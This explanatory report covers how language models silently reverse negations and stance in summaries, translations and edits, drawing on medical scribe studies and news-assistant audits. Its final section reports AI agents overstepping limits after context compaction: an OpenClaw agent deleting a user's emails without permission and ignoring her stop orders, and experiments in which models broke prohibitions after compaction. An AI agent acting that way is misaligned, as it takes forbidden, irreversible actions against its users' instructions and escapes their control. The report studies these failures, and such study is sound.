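# Silent reversals of negation and stance when language models summarise, translate or edit text

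## Negation, stance and what counts as a silent reversal

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of writing and uses them to produce new text. Many people now use such models to shorten, translate, reword or tidy up documents. These are all examples of text transformation, in which a model turns one text (the source) into another (the output) that should keep the source's meaning. A summary leaves things out and a translation replaces every word, but readers of both rely on the output being true to the source.

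A reversal, or polarity flip, is a statement in the output that contradicts the source statement it is based on. For example, a doctor's note might read "The patient does not smoke" and its summary "The patient smokes." The reversal is silent if the output reads fluently and carries no warning, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking the source. Many serious errors are not reversals, because they contradict nothing in the source. Negative words are also an unreliable sign of a reversal, since some contradictions involve none and "not" often does not deny what it seems to deny.

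### Negation cues and scope

Polarity is the difference between affirming something and denying it, as in "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is not open". A negation cue is the word, phrase or part of a word that expresses the denial. In *SEM 2012 Shared Task*, a competition between programs that detect negation, Morante and Blanco (2012) counted single words such as "never", longer expressions such as "by no means", and prefixes and suffixes such as "im-" and "-less" as cues. A cue can also have two separate parts, as in "neither … nor". The competition used Sherlock Holmes stories, and between 18% and 23% of the sentences in each part of this material contained a negation. So, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the figure for English text in general at about 25% in *Thunder-NUBench*, a test of how well models understand negated sentences.

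Several negation cues are easy to overlook. "She left without paying" means that she did not pay, and only "without" marks the negation. *It's not a Non-Issue*, a study of negation in machine translation by Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), includes the example "This engine lacks power", in which "lacks" means "does not have" but has no negative prefix. "Unless" means roughly "if not", so "Do not restart the pump unless the light is green" and "Do not restart the pump if the light is green" give opposite instructions.

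"Until" is trickier still, because the negation may apply only to the date. In Morante and Blanco's example, "The government didn't release the UFO files until 2008", the government did release the files. Hossain and colleagues point out that a translator may write either that a thief was not worried until the police arrived or that the thief only worried when they arrived. The two versions mean the same, but only the first contains a "not", so anyone who checked an output by counting its negative words would raise a false alarm.

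The scope of a cue is the part of the sentence it applies to. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, mark it with brackets, as in "I do not [call customer service often]." The speaker may still call sometimes. They treat recognising the cue and working out its scope as two separate requirements for understanding a negated sentence. Word order can change the scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) compares "With no job will I be happy", which means that no job will make the speaker happy, with "With no job I will be happy", which means that the speaker will be happy without a job. Sometimes the scope is ambiguous even when the word order is fixed. "She didn't marry him because he's poor" can mean that his poverty stopped her from marrying him, or that she married him for some other reason.

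### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a pair of texts is related by entailment, contradiction or neutrality. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. It contradicts the other if the two cannot both be true. If it does neither, the pair is neutral.

For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo (an entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (a contradiction). If the original caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", it is definitely true that animals are outdoors, possibly true that puppies are chasing a stick and definitely false that pets are sitting on a couch. When other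 workers relabelled a sample of the pairs, they agreed most about contradictions, which scored 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Entailments scored 0.72 and neutral pairs 0.60. Human checkers should therefore disagree less about reversals than about additions that the source neither supports nor contradicts, at least in short sentences like these.

Two texts can contradict each other only if they concern the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat and are neutral if they describe different boats. Bowman and colleagues solved this by tying each pair of sentences to a single photo. Summaries, translations and edits don't need this step, because they are supposed to describe the same things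 as their source.

de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, counted two sentences as contradictory when they were extremely unlikely to be true together. The logical standard is stricter than most readers would use, because it requires that no possible world make both sentences true. The looser test suits summaries and translations. "The valve was open" and "The valve was shut" could both be true at different moments, but a nurse or an engineer who reads only the output will not consider that possibility.

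Contradiction is symmetric, so if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. Entailment is not, since "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal" but not the reverse. Language models do not always treat contradiction as symmetric. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested models on pairs of mathematical sentences and found that about one in ten contradictions disappeared from their judgements when the two sentences were swapped.

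Negation and contradiction overlap but are not the same. So and colleagues give the example of a person born in France and the same person born in Italy, two claims that cannot both be true although neither negates the other. By the bare definition, a wrong country or number in a summary would also count as a reversal, but researchers usually classify those errors separately. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) lists wrong names and wrong pronouns separately from negated verbs and from adjectives that contradict the source. The term "polarity flip" fits only the negated verbs and contradictory adjectives, where something affirmed is denied or a direction or judgement becomes its opposite.

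### Kinds of reversal

A model can reach the opposite meaning by several routes. The sentences below are invented.

| Kind | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Cue dropped | The patient is not allergic to penicillin. | The patient is allergic to penicillin. |
| Cue added | The board approved the plan. | The board did not approve the plan. |
| Scope shifted | The pilot saw the warning and did not land. | The pilot did not see the warning and landed. |
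| Antonym substituted | Sales rose in March. | Sales fell in March. |
| Double negative misread | The audit was not without errors. | The audit had no errors. |
| Retraction lost | The plant reported a leak on Monday; on Tuesday it found that there had been none. | The plant had a leak on Monday. |
| Stance reversed | The mayor opposes the new airport. | The mayor supports the new airport. |

Several of these have occurred in real systems. Hossain and colleagues found a dropped negation cue in the output of the best Turkish–English system in a 2018 translation contest. In the human translation, people who cannot take heat from voters are told not to run for office, but the system's version calls such a person "a candidate for state duty". In a Lithuanian–English example from 2019, a lawyer for a dead motorcyclist's family asked for the reversal of a "not guilty" verdict, but in the system's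 translation the lawyer asked "for the conviction to be lifted". Later models have made similar mistakes. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of summaries of stroke-procedure reports, one summary described a successful intervention as unsuccessful.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave in their answers, has a strict test for contradictions within a single answer. Two claims contradict each other only if they concern the same object, under the same conditions and at the same time, and neither has been withdrawn. The same test works for comparing a source with its output. If the writer of the source withdraws a claim, an output that repeats it as current contradicts the source, even though the words appear there. Claims about different times do not contradict each other, so if a patient had no fever on Monday and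 a fever on Wednesday, "The patient had a fever" is not a reversal.

Stance is the position a text takes for, against or neutral towards a claim. It can change without any negative word. Suppose a reviewer lists two merits and five faults of a manuscript and recommends rejection, but a model's rewrite keeps the merits, softens the faults and ends on an encouraging note. Each sentence might pass on its own, so the statement to test is the reviewer's overall position, "The reviewer recommends rejection". A rewrite that amounts to a recommendation to publish contradicts that statement, while one that leaves the reviewer sounding undecided loses the stance without reversing it.

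### Hard cases

"The trial did not show that the drug works" and "The trial showed that the drug does not work" use nearly the same words but make different claims. If S stands for "the trial showed that", p for "the drug works" and ¬ for "not", the first is ¬S(p) and the second is S(¬p). A sound trial that shows the drug does not work has also failed to show that it works, so S(¬p) entails ¬S(p). The converse is false, because a trial with too few patients may show neither. A model that turns ¬S(p) into S(¬p) has therefore added a finding the source does not support. This is a serious overstatement but not a reversal. It would be a reversal if the output read "The trial showed that the drug works", or if the source had added that the question was still open.

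People often mistake a nonsignificant result, meaning data that would be unsurprising if there were no effect, for evidence that there is no effect. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 psychology articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021 that discussed a nonsignificant result. They estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the result as a sign that the effect did not exist, while only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. When a model's summary contains this error, it is worth checking whether the source made it first.

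"No evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm" differ only in the position of "no", but they make different claims. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, a 2009 guide, warned officials against treating inconclusive evidence as proof that a programme had no effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. Supporting that hypothesis takes other methods, such as equivalence tests, which assess whether any effect is too small to matter. "No evidence of harm" is also true when nobody has looked. Rewriting it as "The treatment is safe" overstates the claim, and "There is evidence of harm" reverses it.

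By the same reasoning, "I don't think he will come" ought to differ from "I think he won't come". The forms are again ¬T(p) and T(¬p), with T for "I think that". Yet in ordinary speech they are equivalent, and linguists call the pattern neg-raising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it by something listeners take for granted, namely that the speaker has an opinion one way or the other:

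- T(p) or T(¬p), which the listener assumes;
- ¬T(p), which the speaker says;
- so T(¬p), which the listener concludes.

With verbs of belief and obligation, a negation on the verb can be understood as applying to the clause that follows, so "I don't think the drug works" usually means "I think the drug doesn't work". "Show" does not allow this, because a trial can be inconclusive. A model that swaps one form for the other with "think" has therefore normally kept the meaning. But if the speaker goes on to admit to having no idea, the swap is an overstatement, because the speaker has no opinion to report.

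Changing "not satisfied" to "dissatisfied" strengthens the source, while changing it to "satisfied" reverses it. "Satisfied" and "not satisfied" are what logicians call contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them must be true. "Satisfied" and "dissatisfied" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false, as when a customer is indifferent. "Dissatisfied" therefore entails "not satisfied", but not the other way round. In conversation the difference often disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "not happy" tends to convey "rather unhappy", largely out of politeness, while "not sad" does not convey "happy". The difference matters in a survey with a neutral option, where "40% were not satisfied" includes everyone who ticked the middle box. Double negatives behave similarly. "Not uncommon" is weaker than "common", so changing it to "common" exaggerates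 the claim and changing it to "uncommon" reverses it.

An invented denial is usually a fabrication, although it looks like a reversal. If a note doesn't mention allergies and the summary reads "No known allergies", the denial is a fabrication because nothing in the source supports it. If the note mentions a penicillin allergy on an earlier page, the same words contradict the source and the error is a reversal. A checker who looks only at the nearest matching passage will misclassify that reversal as a fabrication.

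When a summary drops a negative statement entirely, the error is an omission. If the source reads "Do not give aspirin" and the summary never mentions aspirin, nothing in the summary contradicts the source. If the summary instead reads "Give aspirin", it keeps the instruction but loses the negation, which is a reversal. Either error might cause a patient the same harm. The difference matters for detection, because a checker can compare a reversed sentence with its original, whereas an omission leaves no sentence in the summary to compare.

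### Omission, lost hedging, overgeneralisation and fabrication

One invented source sentence can show how reversals differ from the errors people most often confuse with them: "The drug may have eased pain in adults, but it did not reduce fever."

| Output | Relation to the source | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced fever. | Contradiction | Reversal |
| The drug may have eased pain in adults. | Entailment | Omission of the fever result |
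| The drug eased pain in adults. | Neutral | Lost hedging |
| The drug may have eased pain in patients of all ages. | Neutral | Overgeneralisation |
| The drug did not cause nausea. | Neutral | Fabrication |

The output sentence in the omission row is true to the source, so a checker who goes through the output line by line will pass it. Finding omissions requires going through the source line by line and checking what happened to each statement. Reversals can be found by checking in either direction.

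Published error counts rarely divide these errors in the same way. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which examined 100 emergency visits, counted inaccuracies, hallucinations (model output with no basis in the facts or the source) and omissions separately. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* puts neglect, distortion and fabrication of source material into one class, which would include reversals, omissions and inventions. The stroke study classed its change from successful to unsuccessful as a hallucination, along with wrong blood vessels and wrong sides of the body. Readers who want to count only reversals usually have to separate them from a larger total.

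### Why reversals are silent

A negation cue is small, and a sentence is usually just as grammatical without it. When a model drops a "not", it adjusts the verb so that the sentence still reads smoothly. The opposite claim is often just as plausible as the original. Some patients are allergic to penicillin and some boards reject plans, so nothing in "The patient is allergic to penicillin" would alert a reader that the original was "not allergic". In 2020, Hossain and colleagues worried about translation systems whose output was fluent but did not preserve the source's meaning, and fluency has improved since.

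A reversal is most dangerous when it is plausible and occurs only once, because readers are less likely to notice it. The Turkish example produced a strange sentence, in which people who cannot bear criticism are candidates for office, so a careful reader might suspect an error. The Lithuanian example produced an ordinary line of court reporting. If a summary lists a penicillin allergy on one page and denies it on another, a reader can see that something is wrong without checking the source.

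Finding a silent reversal requires checking the source, but this check is less reliable than it sounds. According to work cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people take longer to process negative expressions, make more errors with them and find them harder to remember. When a sentence contains several negations, people can misunderstand it completely. "No head injury is too trivial to ignore" literally means that any head injury may be ignored, however trivial, but most people take it as advice to ignore none. Someone comparing a source like that with a model's paraphrase could easily approve a reversal, or object to a paraphrase that keeps the literal meaning.

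### What a reported rate counts

The same mistakes can yield very different percentages, depending on what they are counted against. Suppose a hospital has a model summarise 40 notes. The summaries contain 1,000 sentences, 100 of which render a negated statement in the notes, and a checker finds that 4 of those 100 are reversed. The rate is 0.4% of sentences and 4% of negated statements. If the four reversals are in four different summaries, 10% of the summaries contain one, and if all four are in the same summary, 2.5% do. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.4%, but a doctor deciding whether to trust the summary of a particular note would care most about the percentage of summaries that contain a reversal.

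The rate per sentence also depends on how much negation the text contains. If 250 of the 1,000 sentences rendered negated statements and the model still got 4% of them wrong, there would be 10 reversals, or 1% of sentences, in up to a quarter of the notes. The model would be no worse at handling negation than before. Hossain and colleagues found that between 9.6% and 20% of the source sentences in translation test sets contained a negation, compared with 23% to 30% in online reviews, books and conversation. A test set with little negation will make a system look safer than it will be in use.

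To calculate the rate per negated statement, a checker has to take the 100 statements from the notes. A dropped cue leaves an affirmative sentence in the summary, so a checker who collected negated sentences from the summaries would miss every reversal of that kind. Added cues reverse affirmative statements, which are among the other 900, so they need a separate count.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of that spread must come from differences between models, tasks and definitions, but some probably comes from the unit of counting. In the invented hospital, the same four mistakes give a rate per note 25 times as high as the rate per sentence.

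## Reversed facts in summaries

The best counts of reversed facts in summaries come from medicine, where several companies sell software that turns a consultation into a written note. Doctors have good reason to check these notes closely, and they usually have a transcript or patient record to check them against. Medical notes also contain many denials, because doctors record both the symptoms a patient has and the ones the patient doesn't have.

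### Doctors' check of 12,999 sentences

The most detailed count by human readers comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of mock consultations with actors as patients. They ran 18 configurations (combinations of instructions and processing steps) on 25 consultations each, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences.

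Fifty doctors checked the notes. Two doctors compared each sentence with the transcript and marked it if the transcript did not support it, and a senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements. The doctors marked 191 sentences, or 1.47%, as hallucinations and sorted them into four kinds.

| Kind of hallucination | Meaning | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The information is not in the transcript | 82 |
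| Negation | The note negates a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | The note mixes up unrelated topics | 33 |
| Causality | The note gives a cause that nobody stated | 20 |

The 56 negations make up just under 30% of the hallucinations and 0.43% of all the sentences, and at most 12% of the notes contained one. Nobody counted the affirmed and denied statements in the transcripts, so it is impossible to calculate how often the model reversed either kind.

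The doctors also checked the transcripts for relevant statements missing from the notes. They found 1,712 omissions among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), so omissions were much more common than reversals.

### What counted as a negation

Asgari and colleagues' published examples clarify their definition. In one, a patient reported tiredness and feeling hot, but the note read "No other significant symptoms." In another, a patient had previously attended hospital for a peanut allergy, but the note read "She has not had any surgeries or hospitalisations." Both notes contain a sweeping denial that rules out something the patient had mentioned. Such a denial is harder to find than a dropped "not" because no single sentence in the transcript matches it. The peanut example is debatable, since someone can attend a hospital without being admitted.

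Denials that nobody had voiced counted as fabrications. For example, one note recorded no stiffness or loss of motion in the joints when the conversation had covered only the neck, and the doctors marked this as a fabrication. The 56 negations are therefore meant to contradict the transcript, which makes them close to reversals as defined above.

The count could still be too low. In both published examples, something reported became a denial. In the opposite case, where a patient denied having a fever and the note recorded one, a doctor could reasonably have called the error either a negation or a fabrication. The checking software also highlighted the transcript sentences that best matched each part of the note, and a doctor who read only those could have marked a reversal as a fabrication.

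An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 (44%) were major, compared with 286 of the 1,712 omissions (17%). Asgari and colleagues called negations the most concerning kind of hallucination, partly because they appeared mostly in the section of the note that sets out the patient's plan. They did not report how many negations were major. If negations were major as often as hallucinations in general, about 25 of the 56 negations would be.

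### What the prompts changed

The 1.47% is an average over good and bad configurations, and one of the 18 sets of notes it covers was written by clinicians for comparison. In the worst configuration described, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from that list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, 28% of the total for all 18 sets. A hospital would not choose an average configuration, so the figure is a poor guide to how a well-tuned system would perform.

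The most relevant prompt change was an instruction to include all the important negations the doctor had elicited, such as "the patient has no fever". The new prompt also required the model always to record whether the patient had drug allergies, and allowed "unknown" as the status of a problem. Over 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from 4 with an earlier prompt to 1, major omissions from 24 to 10 and minor omissions from 114 to 74.

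The instruction about negations may not have caused the fall from 4 to 1. The two prompts also differed in their template and in several other instructions, and the fall could easily be chance. Asgari and colleagues gave no count of negation errors for each prompt in the text of their paper, so the main benefit may have been fewer omitted denials rather than fewer reversed statements. An instruction to always record allergies could even encourage a model to write "no allergies" when nobody had asked about them, although the "unknown" option should help.

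All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the starting prompts came from the company's own note-writing product. Volunteer doctors, paid £5 per note, marked the sentences, but the company's senior clinicians reviewed every annotation and made the final decision on what counted as an error. Asgari and colleagues concluded that their best configurations made fewer errors than human note-takers, based on published figures. In their own comparison, notes written by clinicians had slightly more major hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. Neither comparison includes a count of reversals in human notes, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4 reversed more facts than a doctor would.

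### Two smaller hospital studies

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reversals have no class of their own, but some are easy to pick out from the published list of errors. Doctors found ten inaccuracies in 100 summaries that GPT-4 had written from emergency notes. At least four of the ten were reversals:

- an eye-movement examination for dizzy patients became positive when it had been negative;
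- an abnormal scan of the pelvis became normal;
- a painkiller that staff had ordered but not given became one that the patient had received;
- a patient who had never smoked became a former smoker.

That is about 4% of the summaries, which came from a 2023 model. The doctors rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7. The ten inaccuracies averaged 0.70, the highest of the three classes of error but still below 1, the score for mild and passing distress or discomfort. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had an inaccuracy in 36 of its 100 summaries.

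Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, found no negation errors in 11 summaries that a commercial AI service drafted for patients leaving rehabilitation at their hospital in Kyoto. They compared the drafts with the patients' records, using the same four kinds of hallucination as Asgari and colleagues. Of the 19 hallucinations they found, 12 were contextual, 6 were fabrications and 1 concerned a cause.

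The lack of negations among the 19 errors is only weak evidence that the system does not reverse facts. If 30% of hallucinations were negations, as in the British study, 19 in a row without one would happen less than once in 500 tries. But this calculation assumes that the errors were independent, and 8 of the 19 came from just two patients. It also concerns only the mix of errors. The share of summaries that contain a reversal matters more to a hospital, and the sample for estimating that is only 11 summaries. Even if one summary in eight contained a reversal, a sample of 11 would include none almost a quarter of the time.

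Most of the contextual errors were old information presented as current, such as the level of assistance a patient had needed earlier. If a patient needed help to walk in March but walked unaided in April, a discharge summary that reads "needs help to walk" contradicts the record. This would count as a reversal under the definition above, but Nakano and Imura's scheme classes it as contextual. The zero therefore means only that no error was classed as "negation".

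The two studies are hard to compare for other reasons too. The Japanese system filled in nine fields from written records, while GPT-4 summarised conversations in English. Nakano and Imura also could not know which language model their supplier used, and they warned against direct numerical comparison.

### Three commercial scribes in 2026

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to sign. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. Of the consultations, 57 were from the collection of acted British consultations that Asgari and colleagues had used, 45 were American, and 40 were written by the researchers.

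Language models did most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through each note 12 times, looking for one type of error in each of 11 passes and for any other errors in the twelfth. It found 13,678 candidate errors, which were cut to 5,898 using its own ratings of their importance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each remaining candidate, and a third model decided when they disagreed.

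After review, 618 findings remained, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) had at least one. Because different passes often found the same mistake, Fox and colleagues estimated that the findings represented about 265 distinct errors. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, and access might have prevented some errors, such as invented names. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes had an error.

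One of the 11 targeted searches was for flipped polarity, meaning a denial recorded as a report or a report recorded as a denial. It produced 167 candidates, of which 24 were kept, affecting at most 4.2% of the notes. In one example, a patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both.

Errors in several other classes would also count as reversals. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues classed this as a problem with where the examination findings came from. In another case, staff still had to arrange a heart tracing, but the note recorded it as already done. Fox and colleagues classed this as a plan written up as completed. The 24 findings therefore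 undercount reversals, even among the errors that survived.

The clearest reversal did not fit any of the classes. A doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately corrected this, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the three scribes recorded the splint as treatment given, and one wrote "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues argued that this was not an invention, because the doctor had mentioned the splint, and not a negation error, because the scribe had treated a withdrawn statement as the final decision. But the correction contains the word "not", and the note affirms what the doctor denied, so under the definition used here it is a reversal in which the retraction was lost. The case accounts for 11 findings but only about two distinct errors in a single consultation, so it shows that the failure happens but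 not how often.

People checked only a small part of the results. A doctor among the authors confirmed 20 of 21 findings drawn at random, and an independent clinician confirmed 12 of 12 others. The authors sell tools for evaluating AI systems, so they have some interest in showing that error rates need careful measurement, but they evaluated none of their own products and released the full checking procedure.

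### How the review instruction changed the count

Fox and colleagues then tested how much of their error rate came from the checking procedure. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again. Only the instruction to the reviewer changed, while the transcripts and the model's settings stayed the same.

Under the strict instruction, used for the main count, the model had to refute a candidate if it could find any defensible reason, including paraphrase, justified clinical inference, normal documentation habits or clinical unimportance. When in doubt, it had to reject the candidate. Under the lenient instruction, the model had to act like an informal reviewer before the note was signed and accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor or arguable.

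| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Claude Opus 5 accepted 121 candidates under the strict instruction and 1,023 under the lenient one, including all of the original 121. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 changed the share of accepted candidates by only one percentage point.

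Neither instruction gives the true rate, because people don't agree on what counts as an error worth reporting. The clinicians seem to have been closer to the lenient standard. They reviewed 13 candidates that the strict panel had rated important but rejected, and considered all 13 genuine errors. However, the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever they were asked to check.

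The effect on reversals is probably large as well. Under the lenient instruction, the reviewer accepted between 63% and 94% of candidates in each of the 11 classes with enough examples to measure, including flipped polarity. If that range held for all 167 polarity candidates, the reviewer would have accepted between about 105 and 157 of them, instead of 24.

This makes it very difficult to say whether scribes have improved. Asgari and colleagues found about 12 negation errors per 100 notes with a 2023 model. The 2026 products had about 4 polarity errors per 100 notes by the strict standard and somewhere between 19 and 28 by the lenient one, so they could make a third as many errors as the older model or about twice as many. The studies are also hard to compare because they used different mixtures of consultations, and Fox and colleagues discarded candidate errors of low importance before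 the review began.

Comparisons between products also depend on the instruction. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates accepted was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio fell to 1.2 and the two worst scribes swapped places. Fox and colleagues also cite Vachhani and colleagues (2026), a vendor's research team, who cut the share of content flagged in the same set of notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inference as supported.

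A rate is therefore useful mainly for comparison with another rate measured the same way. A hospital choosing between two scribes, or checking whether an update has made one worse, should run the same consultations through both and review the notes under the same written instruction. A vendor's published percentage cannot replace this test, even if the vendor reported it honestly.

All these medical figures describe draft notes, which a clinician is supposed to read and correct before signing. None of the studies measured how many reversals clinicians missed. Fox and colleagues suspect that fluent errors are the easiest to miss, but they did not test this.

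### News and other fields

Outside medicine, researchers have counted errors in summaries without counting reversals separately. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated the largest recent study of this kind, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), and the BBC led it. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The assistants were not given an article to summarise, but they cited sources, so journalists could check the answers against them.

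*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025) reports that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant issue, including poor sourcing and missing context. About a third of all answers had serious sourcing problems, and about a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information. Reversals would be only part of that fifth.

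The broadcasters also published the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which lists the ways the answers failed. None of its eight classes of inaccuracy is for reversed statements. A few of its examples come close to reversals, but they are in different classes.

Perplexity found no information on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. This is an invented denial rather than a reversal, and the toolkit classes it as a failure of logic.

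Perplexity described surrogacy as completely banned in Czech law, but the law does not regulate surrogacy and so neither prohibits nor permits it. The answer would be a reversal if the page that Perplexity used described the law correctly, but the toolkit does not record what that page said and lists the answer as an error of scope.

In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, contradicting the page it cited, which correctly said that he had died and that Leo XIV had succeeded him. The toolkit classes this error as out-of-date information, along with Copilot's answer that Sweden had not yet joined NATO. Copilot's answer was also wrong, but it agreed with the 2023 article it cited, so it was not a reversal. Finding a newer article can prevent Copilot's mistake, but it would not have helped ChatGPT, which already had the correct information.

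Nobody appears to have published a count of reversals in summaries of legal documents, meetings or ordinary web search results. The medical figures are a poor substitute, because the errors depend on what a text affirms and denies. Many denials in a doctor's note concern symptoms, and the typical reversal in the British study was a sweeping "no other symptoms". Contracts contain prohibitions and exceptions, and meeting minutes must track proposals that people made and then dropped. The thumb splint is the nearest medical equivalent to a dropped proposal, and it came from a single consultation.

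## Prohibitions lost when an agent condenses its own history

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as an email program. Long tasks produce more text than the model can take in at once, so a model summarises the work so far and the agent continues from the summary, which a person may never read. If the summary leaves out a user's prohibition, the agent may do what the user forbade.

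### How context compaction works

Within a session, a model knows only what is in the text it receives at each step. This text, the context, holds the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of its actions, such as the contents of a file. Its maximum length is the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Context compaction keeps an agent within this limit by replacing its long history with a shorter summary. Anthropic describes the process to developers in four steps:

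1. The software counts the tokens after each turn.
2. When the count passes a threshold, the software requests compaction.
3. Once the current turn is over, a model summarises the history.
4. The software replaces the history with the summary, and the agent carries on with the task.

By default, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software compacts an agent's history once it fills 90% of the context window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. After compaction, the agent sends the model only the summary and whatever follows it. Anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in that session, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). An agent can reopen a file to recover its contents, but an instruction that the user typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a version that returns the compacted history in encrypted form, so a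 developer cannot read it to see what is missing.

### How an omission can work as a reversal

Leaving a prohibition out of a summary is normally just an omission, but in a compaction summary it can act as a reversal, because the agent also takes its instructions from the summary. Suppose a user writes, "Find the duplicate files, but do not delete any until I confirm", and the summary reads, "The user wants to deal with duplicate files. The agent has found 340." Both sentences are true, but deleting the files is now the obvious next step and appears to be permitted.

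A reversed sentence, such as "The user has approved the deletions", would give a checker something to compare with the history, unlike the omission. Reversals seem to be rare in compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used a model to extract 269 constraints from 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. A model judge found that the next summary had lost 19% of them, or about 51, but it labelled only 3 as contradicted.

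An omission is also less certain to cause harm, because an agent with no rule to follow may still behave as the user wanted. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) asked seven models to do things that a rule prohibited, such as emailing someone outside the company. The models never broke the rule when they could see it in full, but they broke it in 30% of cases after compaction. When they had never received the rule, they did the prohibited thing in 47% of cases. The effect was much larger for company rules, such as a spending limit, than for acts that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction is therefore most dangerous for rules that a model has no reason to follow unless told to.

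### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, had begun deleting her emails without permission. Willison (2026), a blogger, reproduced her account. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but she said the real one "was too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

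Yue's screenshot shows three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, while the agent kept running commands to clear old emails. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reported that the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

According to Fortune (2026), the test inbox had worked for weeks, and Yue called relying on it a "rookie mistake". If it was too small to trigger compaction, those weeks could not have revealed the problem.

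The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to Yue herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when another user suggested the agent might have had instructions to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. The lost instruction also does not explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop that Yue sent after it had begun deleting her emails.

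### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation under controlled conditions. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, a mailbox of 460 emails. They asked the agent to suggest deletions and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, it was compacted using OpenClaw's summarising prompt. A script then told the agent to continue, with phrases such as "Keep going", but never approved a deletion.

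| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

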